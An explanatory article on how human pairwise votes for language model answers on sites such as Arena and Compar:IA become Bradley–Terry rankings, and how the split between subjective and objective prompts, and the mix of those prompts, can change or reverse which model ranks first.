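# How human preference judgments of language model outputs vary between subjective and objective prompts

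## How paired votes become a ranking of models

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, which can be anything from a sum to a request for a wedding speech. The reply to a sum is easy to check, but there is no correct wedding speech to compare a reply against, so developers and researchers show someone two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. Public rankings of models are based on these pairwise votes, and developers also use them to train models.

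Both uses assume that a vote means roughly the same thing wherever it comes from, which may not be true. An answer to an objective prompt, such as the sum, can be shown to be right or wrong, while a subjective prompt, such as the speech, has several good answers, and competent people will choose differently among them. If votes favour one model on sums and another on speeches, the cause could be what the answers say, how they look, or who is voting, and the votes alone don't show which.

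### One vote on Arena

Much of the evidence comes from Arena, a free public website where researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego began collecting votes in April 2023. It was originally called Chatbot Arena, and later became a company that used the name LMArena before shortening it to Arena.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, describes four possible votes: one for each answer, "tie", and "both are bad". A visitor who can't decide may continue the conversation with both models and vote later. The site reveals which model wrote which answer only after the vote, then draws a new pair. Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026,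 describes the same sequence.

The anonymity matters because people who know a response comes from a famous model may favor it for the model's reputation. Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that named a model or company. Visitors to the site can also pick two models by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the ranking.

Arena asks voters to compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that it would be hard to hold so many voters to one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. However, the votes come without reasons. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs" and leaves them to decide what those needs are. One person may have checked the arithmetic, while another may have skimmed both answers and picked the tidier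 one.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Counting wins would be a poor way to rank the models, because some meet stronger opponents than others. The standard remedy is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every model a single number, its strength. Write *a* for the strength of model A and *b* for the strength of model B. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

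The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference *a − b*. It equals one half when the strengths are equal and rises towards 1, without reaching it, as *a − b* grows. Because the function depends only on this difference, adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction.

Researchers can't observe the strengths directly, so they usually estimate them with logistic regression, a routine method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes how this works. Each vote is a row in a table, and each model has a column. The row holds +1 in the column of model A, −1 in the column of model B and 0 everywhere else, and the outcome is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The software then looks for the strengths that would make the observed votes most probable.

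Suppose there are only two models and A wins 64 of 100 votes. The fitted difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(64/36), or about 0.575. With two models the fit always reproduces the observed win rate exactly, but with three it may not. If A leads B by 0.575 and B leads C by 0.575, the formula implies that A leads C by 1.15, which means a win rate of 76%. If the votes between A and C show a different rate, the regression produces strengths that fit all three pairings reasonably well but perhaps none of them perfectly.

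For Arena, Chiang and colleagues collected more votes on closely matched pairs of models, where the uncertainty is greatest. They then weighted the votes in the regression so that the scores came out as if every pair had been equally likely to be chosen.

The site first used the Elo system from chess. Elo updates two players' ratings after each game, with larger changes for more surprising results, so recent games count more than old ones. This suits chess players, whose skill can change over time. The site later moved to Bradley–Terry. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explained in its blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that most language models stay fixed once released and the site has the full history of votes, so the order of the votes need not matter. The change made the ratings more stable. The leaderboard continued to use the name "Elo" and the chess scale after the switch.

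### What a gap in rating points means

Raw strengths are awkward to read, and leaderboards stretch them onto the chess scale:

rating = 1000 + 400 × strength / ln 10

The 1000 is only a reference value. The 400 sets the size of a point so that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. This change of scale leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, and Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call it "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*.

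For a lead of 100 points, dividing by 400 gives 0.25, and ten to the power 0.25 is about 1.78. The odds that the stronger model wins are therefore about 1.78 to 1, so it should win 1.78 / 2.78, or about 64%, of the time, as model A did in the example above.

| Lead in points | Odds for the stronger model | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
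| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

These leaderboard leads are smaller than they look. *Arena-Rank*, the documentation for LMArena's ranking software, includes a worked example on votes from 2025 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks tenth with 1061. A 63-point gap means that the first model should beat the tenth about 59% of the time. Anything that influences voters enough to change a win rate by a few percentage points could therefore reorder much of a top ten.

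Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, so absolute scores can't be compared across leaderboards. To give the scale a reference point for one comparison over time, LMArena fixed the score of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points.

### Intervals and ties

Because each score is based on a limited number of votes, leaderboards show a 95% confidence interval beside it. If the site repeatedly collected the same number of votes from the same crowd and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes from that crowd would give. In LMArena's worked example, the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 1118 to 1131, while the interval for the March 2025 preview version is more than twice as wide, from 1082 to 1114. Wide intervals are usually due to fewer votes, as LMSYS noted of newly added models.

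Arena now uses these intervals to give each model a "rank spread", the best and worst places it could hold given all the models' intervals, and treats two models as tied when their spreads overlap. Within that top ten, the March preview could rank anywhere from second to sixth. The intervals and spreads account only for chance in which votes were collected. A different crowd, or the same crowd with different prompts, might produce a score well outside the interval, and collecting a million more votes from the original crowd would not reveal this.

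The Bradley–Terry formula covers only wins and losses, so ties need a rule. Over a third of Chatbot Arena's early votes were ties, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) points out that the site's rating method suits contests with clear winners and losers. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Zilinskas and colleagues drop ties altogether. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for one of the public datasets, scores a tie as a half for each model but "both are bad" as a loss for each.

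The treatment of ties changes the measured gap between two models. If model A wins 48 votes, model B wins 27, and 25 are ties, dropping the ties gives A 64% of the remaining votes and a lead of 100 rating points. Counting each tie as half a win for each model reduces A's share to 60.5% and its lead to 74 points. Two studies can therefore report different gaps from the same votes, regardless of the prompts.

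### The public data and the people behind them

Arena has published samples of its votes, and later studies rely heavily on two of them. In *Arena Explorer*, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2025) announced the 100k release in February, with about 100,000 conversations and the votes on them. The 140k release followed that summer and covers votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025. Each row contains the two models' names, the conversation, the result (one of the four options) and counts of length and formatting. A language model also tagged each row with categories such as mathematics, creative writing and code. Slightly more than half of the recent prompts were in English, and the rest were in over a hundred other languages.

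The 140k release is more complicated because visitors to the redesigned site can continue the conversation after they vote and see the models' names. The winning answer then becomes part of the conversation that the next two models receive. About 70% of the votes are the first in their session. In the rest, voters are judging replies to a conversation that another model partly wrote.

The French government runs an arena called Compar:IA through its Ministry of Culture and its digital affairs directorate. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with about 89% of the material in French. As on Arena, users compare answers side by side and see the models' names only after voting. They can also react to single messages, and when the names appear they see an estimate of the energy each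 answer used. The site fits a Bradley–Terry ranking to the votes and reactions together. Zilinskas and colleagues used the July 2026 release, which yielded 137,293 French votes with a clear winner. In 19% of these votes, users had chosen the two models, though they still voted blind.

Voters on both sites write their own prompts, although Compar:IA also offers suggestions, which fewer than 6% of queries use. As a result, the prompts are varied. Chiang and colleagues sorted early Arena prompts into 600 topics, and the largest held about 1% of the total. The same question also rarely comes up twice, so the data seldom include two people's votes on the same pair of answers. Because voters choose what to ask, those who ask for proofs are probably mostly different people from those who ask for sonnets. A difference between votes on the two could therefore come from the task or from the voters.

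The voters' backgrounds are known only roughly. Chiang and colleagues counted about 90,000 users behind Arena's first 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three votes each, and expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Arena now describes its users more broadly, including students, developers and "everyday users". Compar:IA requires no account and does not collect users' ages, professions or levels of education. Termignon and colleagues think its users are disproportionately people already interested in AI. They also note wide use in schools and universities, which may be why science, technology and education make up about a third of its topics. They suspect that visitors to any arena send short prompts meant to test the models, and that few people paste confidential work into a site that may publish it.

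Human votes are slow to gather, so developers often use a reward model or an LLM judge instead. Developers train a reward model on preference data to score answers, and can use the scores to train or evaluate other models. An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades answers. According to Arena, most language models are trained against one or the other as an approximation of human preference.

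### One number for all prompts and all people

The Bradley–Terry formula has a term for each model but none for the prompt or the voter. Anyone who fits it to all of an arena's votes therefore assumes that a model's lead over a rival is the same for every voter and every prompt, whether the prompt asks for the answer to an arithmetic problem or for a wedding speech. This assumption predates language models. Courcoux and Séménou (1997), writing about consumers who compare products in pairs, observed that the classic paired-comparison models are commonly used under a hypothesis of homogeneity.

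The mix of prompts can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of votes on objective prompts but only 40% on subjective ones. If visitors send equal numbers of each, A wins 55% of votes overall and leads by 35 Elo points. If four in five prompts are subjective, A wins 46% and trails by 28 points, even though neither the models nor people's opinions of them have changed. The mix of voters can have the same effect when two groups have different tastes.

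Chiang and colleagues point out that the estimates keep sound statistical properties even when the formula is false, provided the intervals are computed with a suitable method. The scores then estimate the best single summary of the votes, which is specific to the mixture of prompts and people that produced them. Researchers can relax the assumption by letting strengths vary with the prompt, or by adding measured differences in presentation to the regression, which is known as style control.

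When Chiang and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4 beat the open model Llama-2-70b-chat on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but on only 53% of those about films.

In 2023 LMSYS began to score two versions of GPT-4 separately, and the March version scored 1201 points while its June replacement scored 1152. People may have preferred the older version, but LMSYS could not rule out other explanations. Most of the March version's votes dated from before July, so the visitors or their prompts may have changed since then, or the version may have scored higher because it had never been compared with the newer models. To test this, LMSYS put the March version back online. It was still doing well after 1,000 new votes, which is evidence against a change in visitors alone, though 1,000 votes were too few to settle the question.

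## What makes a prompt subjective or objective

Researchers have to classify prompts before they can let a model's strength vary with the kind of prompt, and only the extremes are easy to classify. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call "When was Netflix founded?" purely objective and "What should I name my child?" purely subjective. They write that, in practice, the tasks people give to models contain both objective and subjective factors.

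Subjective and objective prompts overlap, because a prompt can have demonstrably wrong answers while competent people prefer different good ones. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "How many divisors does 196 have?" The only correct answer is nine, but one reply may list the divisors while another derives the number from the prime factors, and good mathematicians could prefer either. Calling this prompt objective means that correctness is the main difference between good and bad replies.

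### Open-ended, subjective and hard to check

A prompt can be open-ended, subjective or hard to check without being either of the other two, though researchers often use these terms interchangeably.

A prompt is open-ended if it has many acceptable answers. "Name one Spanish-speaking country", another example from Jain and colleagues, has about twenty, and each can be checked in an atlas, so the prompt is open-ended and objective. "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" is closed-ended, since the answer is yes or no, but subjective, since sensible people disagree on which.

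Whether an answer can be checked depends on who is checking it. Jain and colleagues asked 22 people whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully, and left out mathematics problems, which had definite solutions, because these people were not proficient in mathematics. *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, lists "What is the billionth largest prime number?" among its sample mathematics prompts. If the person asking meant the billionth prime, the answer is a single number, but few people would recognise it. Someone voting on two different numbers may have to choose the answer that looks more trustworthy, even though the prompt is objective.

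A prompt can still be subjective even when experts can check the answers. Blumer and colleagues give the example of business plans, where an expert's rating depends partly on how much weight the expert gives to novelty relative to the capital required.

Subjective choices can follow a pattern even when there is no right answer. Blumer and colleagues asked five language models to choose between pairs of random numbers, with no reason to prefer either number, and each model chose the larger one in 70% to 79% of comparisons. This evidence comes from models rather than people.

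Jain and colleagues treat the distinction between objective and subjective prompts as a spectrum and sort tasks into eight types along it. Four have verifiable answers: a single fact, any one of several facts, a random pick such as a die roll, and a problem with one solution. Design problems, such as arranging a room for comfort and low energy use, and encyclopedia questions, such as why Isaac Newton is famous, are partly verifiable. Creative writing and advice are at the unverifiable end.

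### How studies sort prompts

Arena has millions of prompts, too many for people to sort by hand, so most labels come from a language model that applies a written rule.

To identify prompts for Arena's creative-writing category, Li and colleagues gave a model a checklist covering originality and imagination, emotional or artistic expression, unique perspectives, and writing that goes beyond factual reporting. A request for a thank-you email doesn't qualify, but a request for a "humorously sarcastic" one does. Philosophical questions also qualify if simple fact-checking can't answer them, as in the sample prompt "what is the true motive of life?"

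The creative writing category is narrower than the set of subjective prompts. A request for a plain thank-you email falls outside it, for example, but competent people could easily prefer different responses. The prompts outside the category are therefore a mixture of subjective and objective ones, so comparing creative writing with everything else is not the same as comparing subjective prompts with objective ones.

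Arena's mathematics category is closer to a set of objective prompts. It includes only prompts that require calculation or logical deduction, such as finding the derivative of a given function, and excludes requests to explain what a derivative is. Arena identifies coding prompts with a simple program that looks for code blocks, programming language names and similar clues in the prompt and the answers. A prompt can belong to several categories.

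Arena also has a category for hard prompts, based on seven criteria. In the research paper behind it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had GPT-4 Turbo decide whether each prompt:

- asks for a specific, well-defined output (specificity)
- tests knowledge of a particular field (domain knowledge)
- has several parts or levels (complexity)
- requires active problem-solving
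- requires creativity
- requires technical accuracy
- relates to a real-world application

A prompt's hardness score is the number of criteria it meets. Creativity raises the score as much as technical accuracy does, so a hard prompt isn't necessarily objective. But the highest-scoring topics were technical ones such as game development and mathematical proofs, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low.

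Some researchers use individual criteria to separate the two kinds of prompt. When Arena analysed votes on Meta's model Llama 3, it treated prompts that lacked specificity as open-ended. But a prompt can be very specific and still subjective, such as a request for a sonnet about a refrigerator.

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) used the prompts in Arena's 100k release that were tagged for creativity or real-world application but not for technical accuracy. Removing non-English conversations and "both are bad" votes left 10,794 votes.

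Their rule could classify some objective prompts as subjective. One of Arena's sample hard prompts comes from a gym member who let a student discount lapse and wants to know whether this saved money. The answer can be calculated, but because the question is about the real world, the rule would classify it as subjective unless the labelling model had tagged it for technical accuracy.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, designed a filter for a different purpose. They were studying the values that Anthropic's Claude models express, and wanted to set aside conversations where values were unlikely to matter. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku place 700,000 conversations on a scale with four levels:

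| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Purely objective | The capital of France; whether a database query has valid syntax |
| Mostly objective | Debugging a function; the symptoms of diabetes |
| Mostly subjective | A two-week itinerary for Italy; how to structure an application |
| Purely subjective | Whether to change careers; which programming language to learn first |

The two middle levels differ in whether the response can be verified against definitive standards. Debugging is on the objective side because the program has to work, even if several fixes would work. Huang and colleagues kept the two subjective levels, which made up 44% of the conversations. Topic labels can mislead, as the last example in the table shows. A prompt asking whether to learn Python or Java first would probably end up in Arena's coding category because it names programming languages.

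Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, reduced this scale to one yes-or-no question: "Does the assistant's reply require giving a subjective judgment?" The answer is yes for requests that invite "opinion, preference, creative generation, advice, or other context-dependent interpretation", and no for definitions, calculations, technical explanations and factual information. They dropped the objective prompts because they expected correctness to decide most of those votes, and their method was unlikely to detect correctness. This step and other cleaning left 27,734 pairs of answers from three datasets, including Arena's 100k release.

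In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts by how many valid answers each had. They used GPT-4o to label queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and obtained 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed-ended queries.

### How well the labels have been checked

| Labels | Labelled by | Reported check |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's creative-writing category | Llama 3.1 70B | 96.1% accuracy against labels from GPT-4o mini |
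| The seven hardness criteria | GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% agreement with the majority of three other models, on 200 prompts |
| Four levels, Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Reviewers found 97.8% of 90 conversations on the correct side of the line |
| Eight task types, Jain and colleagues | Several models | 82% to 86% agreement with reference labels for three commercial models |
| Open- or closed-ended, Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | People confirmed that a subset of 100 queries was open-ended |
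| Yes-or-no filter, Wedgwood and colleagues | A language model | None |
| Combination of tags, Jia and colleagues | Arena's existing tags | None of the labels themselves |

The classifier's 96.1% accuracy for creative writing partly reflects how rare creative prompts are. The classifier found 96.6% of the prompts that GPT-4o mini had labelled creative, but only 66.7% of the prompts it picked out had that label. Together, these three figures imply that GPT-4o mini labelled about 7.5% of the prompts creative. A classifier that never labelled anything creative would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

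The 66.7% figure matters more because it means a third of the prompts in the category may not belong there. This would tend to make differences between models look smaller. Suppose a model wins 58% of votes on creative prompts and 50% on all others. If a third of the prompts in the creative writing category are not creative, the model's measured win rate there is about 55%.

Language models also produced the reference labels for the creative-writing category and the hardness criteria. Agreement between models shows that the rule is clear enough to apply consistently, but the models could all misread it in a way that people would notice.

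Huang and colleagues used human reviewers but didn't test whether two reviewers would give the same conversation the same label. Jain and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Two of them independently sorted 200 prompts into the eight types and disagreed on only 11. People who hadn't helped design the categories might disagree more often.

Jia and colleagues had two people read 50 pairs of answers, and both answers were acceptable in over 92% of cases. This is expected of subjective prompts, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the researchers had already removed "both are bad" votes and two good models will often both answer a simple factual question correctly.

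### Hard cases

One visitor to Arena asked, "What is entropy? Explain using only words that start by a or t". Anyone can check the spelling rule, someone who knows physics can check the explanation, and which answer is more enjoyable is a matter of taste. Arena published both answers, and neither follows the rule. Llama 3's explanation breaks it with 8 of its 56 words, including "orderly" and "result", and GPT-4 Turbo's with 14 of its 75, starting with "Entropy". Llama 3 also added a cheerful greeting and a sign-off, which bring its total to 26 if they count. People could therefore disagree about which answer did better even on the objective part of this prompt. The visitor voted for Llama 3, but the vote doesn't show whether the reason was the spelling, the physics or the cheerfulness.

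Whether code works is an objective question, but when two programs both work, the voter has to choose between them on other grounds. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python snippets in which both snippets solve the same problem. The snippets in each pair differ in one of four ways: how many comments they contain, how far they divide the work into separate functions, how readable they are, or how quickly their running time and memory use grow with larger inputs. The researchers told 73 programming experts what the difference was, and three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale from strongly preferring one snippet to strongly preferring the other.

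Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 for two people picking at random from the six points. The random figure is only a rough baseline, because raters may not use all six points equally often. The experts disagreed most about comments (1.93) and least about readability (1.49). They were trained programmers who knew what they were comparing, so most of the disagreement probably reflects different preferences rather than a failure to notice the difference.

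A program's demands on time and memory are partly objective, because mathematics can show how they grow. Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 pairs of programs on which GPT-5 disagreed with at least one expert about these demands. In some cases GPT-5 favoured the program that was faster on average, while experts may have been thinking of the worst case, which is a difference in priorities. In other cases GPT-5 made the mistake of ignoring known limits on a program's speed. Both kinds of disagreement would look the same in the ratings alone.

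Studies classify translation differently. Arena's analysis of Llama 3 groups it with mathematics as a closed-ended technical task. Jain and colleagues match translation work both to tasks with many verifiable answers and to creative writing. Either classification can be right, depending on the text. A wrong dose on a translated medicine label is an error, but two translators who understand every word of a poem may still disagree about whether to keep the rhyme.

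Medical advice combines facts, personal priorities and claims that most people can't check. Huang and colleagues class a question about the symptoms of diabetes as mostly objective. The filter used by Wedgwood and colleagues treats requests for advice as subjective, including a patient's question about whether to start a drug. Two patients with the same facts might reasonably choose differently because one minds the side effects more. But the answer will also contain claims about what those side effects are, which are true or false. If a study labels the whole prompt subjective, a vote for an answer with a dangerous error may look like an expression of taste.

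Everyone knows what a hot dog is, so people who disagree about whether it is a sandwich are disagreeing about the meaning of "sandwich". The prompt becomes objective if it asks whether a particular tax code counts a hot dog as a sandwich. The yes-or-no filter gives little guidance on the original question because it treats requests for opinions as subjective and requests for definitions as objective, and the question could be either.

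### Moving the line changes the evidence

Researchers classify requests for explanations differently. Jiang and colleagues count explaining a concept as open-ended because there are many good ways to do it. Huang and colleagues classify an explanation of photosynthesis as objective, and Wedgwood and colleagues do the same for technical explanations in general. About 24% of the open-ended queries that Jiang and colleagues collected involve explaining a concept. If none of these counted as open-ended, the open-ended share of their data would fall from 75% to 57%.

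A shift of this size could reverse a finding about which model does better on subjective prompts. Suppose model A wins 55% of votes on stories, 40% on explanations and 50% on calculations, with equal numbers of votes on each. If explanations count as subjective, A wins 47.5% of the subjective votes and 50% of the objective ones, so it appears slightly better on objective prompts. If explanations count as objective, A wins 55% of the subjective votes and 45% of the objective ones, so it appears better on subjective prompts.

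## Whether different models win on the two kinds of prompt

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and its larger version, Llama 3 70B, quickly rose to the top of Arena's English ranking, about level with the best commercial models. LMSYS's May 2024 blog post *What's up with Llama 3?* covers votes between Llama 3 70B and five rivals: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Leaving out ties, Llama 3 70B won 49.6% of the 5,615 votes, and between 47.7% and 51.3% against each rival.

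Despite this near tie, results differed widely between prompts. Llama 3 did well on writing and brainstorming, and did worst on technical tasks such as mathematics and translation. Its highest win rate was on data processing, but that topic had only 19 votes. LMSYS used Llama 3 itself to sort the prompts into topics. Sorting mistakes would probably have made the difference look smaller rather than created it, because the topic depended on the prompt and not on which model won.

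LMSYS also took 1,000 votes on Llama 3 against the three top-ranked models and counted how many of Arena's seven hardness criteria each prompt met. As the count rose, Llama 3 fell "from a high 50% win rate to a low 40% win rate".

Hard prompts can also be subjective, so LMSYS fitted a decision tree to find which criteria lay behind the decline. This method finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the prompts a model tends to win from those it tends to lose, divides the votes by the answer, and repeats the process within each group. The first split was on whether the prompt asked for something specific. Llama 3 won around 60% of votes on open-ended creative prompts, such as a request for the first chapter of a novel. It did worse on closed-ended reasoning questions with no real-world use, such as logic puzzles.

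A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 rating points, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place in LMArena's worked example from 2025. Some of this lead may be due to chance, because a decision tree searches for the groups with the most extreme win rates. A new set of votes would probably show a smaller lead.

LMSYS checked two other explanations for Llama 3's high ranking. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates, and removing them changed the win rate against any rival by at most 1.4 percentage points. A few enthusiasts might also have voted many times, since one person cast 65 of the votes on Llama 3. But when LMSYS calculated a win rate for each voter and then averaged the voters equally, the result was 54.3%, compared with 54.1% when every vote counted equally. (These figures cover all of Llama 3's opponents and count ties as half a win.)

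Neither check shows whether the same people send both kinds of prompt, so the difference could still come from the voters.

Llama 3 also used exclamation marks more often than its rivals, and GPT-3.5, rating answers from 1 to 5, scored its answers as more positive, friendly and conversational. All of these traits were more common in Llama 3's winning answers than in its losing ones, but the differences were small, especially for positivity and friendliness, and LMSYS drew no firm conclusion from them. The comparison also covered all prompts together, so it can't show whether a cheerful tone matters more on subjective prompts than on objective ones.

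### Letting strength depend on the prompt

The Llama 3 analysis follows one model through different groups of prompts. To see whether a whole ranking changes, researchers need a formula in which every model's strength can vary with the prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, use a contextual Bradley–Terry model. The chance that A beats B still depends only on the difference in their strengths, but each strength is now a sum:

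strength of A on a prompt = A's baseline + A's effect for each tag the prompt carries

Suppose A's baseline is 0.2 higher than B's, and the tag "creative writing" lowers A's strength relative to B's by 0.5. A should then win 55% of votes on a prompt with no tags. On a prompt with only that tag, A trails by 0.3 and should win 43%.

Researchers can estimate these effects with the same logistic regression as before by adding a column for each combination of model and tag to the existing column for each model. Avelar Menendez and colleagues fitted this regression to ten models from Arena's 140k release, using ten tags: code, mathematics, creative writing and the seven hardness criteria. This gives ten baselines and 100 tag effects. Because votes measure only differences between models, they made the ten baselines add up to zero, and also the ten models' effects for each tag.

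They dropped ties and treated each exchange in a longer conversation as an independent comparison. One person usually judges all the exchanges in a conversation, so the resulting intervals are probably a little too narrow.

### How to put an interval on a rank

Sorting models by estimated strength always produces a first and a last place, even if the votes don't show a clear difference between them. Avelar Menendez and colleagues therefore give each model a confidence set, the range of places it could plausibly hold for a given combination of tags.

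For each pair of models, they estimate the difference in strength and repeatedly resample the data to measure the uncertainty of that estimate. They then make the intervals wide enough to have 95% confidence that all the comparisons needed for a rank are correct at once. If the interval for model A's strength minus model B's lies entirely above zero, A is clearly stronger. If it includes zero, the order of the two is unresolved.

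A model's range of possible places comes from counting the models that are clearly stronger or clearly weaker than it. If two of ten models are clearly stronger than A and five are clearly weaker, A can't be higher than third or lower than fifth, so its set is [3, 5].

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap can miss a real difference between them. If one model scores 1500 ± 6 and another 1490 ± 6, their intervals overlap, but the difference is about 10 ± 8.5, which excludes zero. The margin is 8.5 rather than 12 because the errors in two independent scores partly cancel. Arena builds its rank spreads from the models' separate intervals, so some spreads may be wider than necessary.

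The method also shows when an apparent change in rank has little support. Avelar Menendez and colleagues tested it on about 55,000 earlier Arena votes, letting the strengths of five older models vary with prompt length, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The estimated order changed and became less certain as prompts grew longer. One version of GPT-4 was clearly first on prompts of up to 240 tokens, but beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five models could have held any place.

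### Qwen-Max and Grok-4

Two of the ten models, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and xAI's Grok-4, ranked very differently on the two kinds of prompt. The table gives each model's estimated rank out of ten, followed by its 95% confidence set.

| Tags on the prompt | Qwen-Max | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex coding (six tags) | 2 [1, 3] | 10 [10, 10] |
| Creative (several tags) | 9 [4, 10] | 1 [1, 1] |
| Code only | 1 [1, 4] | 5 [3, 8] |
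| Mathematics only | 1 [1, 7] | 2 [1, 7] |
| Problem-solving only | 2 [1, 8] | 9 [6, 10] |
| Creative writing only | 6 [1, 10] | 2 [1, 6] |
| Creativity only | 4 [2, 9] | 1 [1, 2] |
| Specificity only | 10 [6, 10] | 1 [1, 1] |

For both models, the set for complex coding doesn't overlap the set for creative prompts, so these reversals are too large to be due to chance in the votes if the formula is roughly right.

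The first two rows combine tags. Complex coding combines six (code, complexity, domain knowledge, problem-solving, real-world application and technical accuracy), and the formula adds up their effects. Small effects in the same direction can therefore produce a large gap. Suppose two models have equal baselines and each of the six tags lowers one model's relative strength by 0.15. That model should win 46% of votes with one tag but only 29% with all six. This may be why Grok-4 comes last on complex coding even though its estimated rank for code alone is fifth.

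Adding the effects assumes that each tag has the same effect whatever the prompt's other tags are, which may be wrong. A model might do well on code and on complex prompts but poorly on complex code, and the formula has no term for this.

It is also unclear which tags the creative row covers. Avelar Menendez and colleagues list creativity, creative writing, real-world application and specificity in their main text, but only the first two in a figure caption. The difference matters because specificity is the tag on which Grok-4 is most clearly first. In the Llama 3 analysis, prompts counted as open-ended if they lacked specificity. Grok-4's first place in the creative row may therefore partly reflect success with detailed requests. But it also ranks near the top for creativity alone, so specificity can't be the whole explanation.

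Arena's tags can be odd. One prompt in the data asks for five catchy brand names that combine Lego with building a résumé. Its tags are domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy, but not creativity or creative writing.

The evidence for reversals is weaker for the other models. Of the 100 intervals for single tags, 77 cover at least six of the ten places. Some models also seem to be better or worse at almost everything. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have estimated ranks in the top five for every tag, and Amazon's Nova Pro never ranks higher than seventh.

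The sets for complex coding are generally narrower than those for creative prompts. Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest that coding may have more votes or clearer preferences, and they attribute the wider creative sets to subjectivity and differences between people. The widths alone can't establish this, because a set will also be wide if there are few votes or the models are closely matched, even when every voter has the same taste.

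Grok-4's results also show why "objective" is too broad a category. People can check answers in both mathematics and coding, but Grok-4 could rank anywhere from first to seventh on mathematics and is clearly last on complex coding. A study that averaged the two would hide this difference.

### How the prompt mix decides the overall ranking

Because of reversals like these, the mix of prompts can determine which model ranks higher overall. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, make this dependence explicit by defining a model's overall score as the average of its prompt-specific scores across the prompts people send.

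Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes on open-ended prompts and 42% on objective ones. If a share *p* of the prompts is open-ended, A's overall win rate is

0.60*p* + 0.42(1 − *p*) = 0.42 + 0.18*p*

This exceeds one half when *p* is more than 0.08 / 0.18, or about 44.4%. Averaging Bradley–Terry strengths instead of win rates gives a threshold of 44.3%.

The vote counts on Arena's category leaderboards give an estimate of its mix of prompts. On 22 November 2026, its overall text ranking had 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Software and IT services had 3,086,586 votes, or 33% of that total, creative writing had 1,508,322 (16%), and mathematics had 726,401 (8%).

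These categories can overlap, and many prompts belong to none of them. The software category is also broader than requests for code. In May 2026 Arena's separate coding category had 1,153,094 votes, well under half of the software total six months later. So the counts don't reveal how many prompts are open-ended, and different assumptions lead to different winners:

| What counts as open-ended | Share of prompts | A's overall win rate | A's lead in rating points |
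|---|---|---|---|
| Only creative writing on Arena | 16% | 45% | −35 |
| Subjective conversations with Claude, as Huang and colleagues label them | 44% | 50% | −1 |
| Everything on Arena except mathematics and software | At least 59% | At least 53% | At least 18 |
| Open-ended ChatGPT queries, as Jiang and colleagues label them | 75% | 55% | 38 |

The votes within each kind of prompt are the same in every row. In practice, moving a prompt from one category to the other would also change the two win rates, so the effect could be larger or smaller than in the table.

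Arena's mix of prompts also changes over time. LMArena found that hard prompts made up about a third of recent prompts in mid-2025. The shares of coding and hard prompts had risen since earlier that spring, while those of mathematics and creative writing had fallen. The recorded share of instruction-following prompts also fell, but largely because LMArena had switched to a more selective labelling model.

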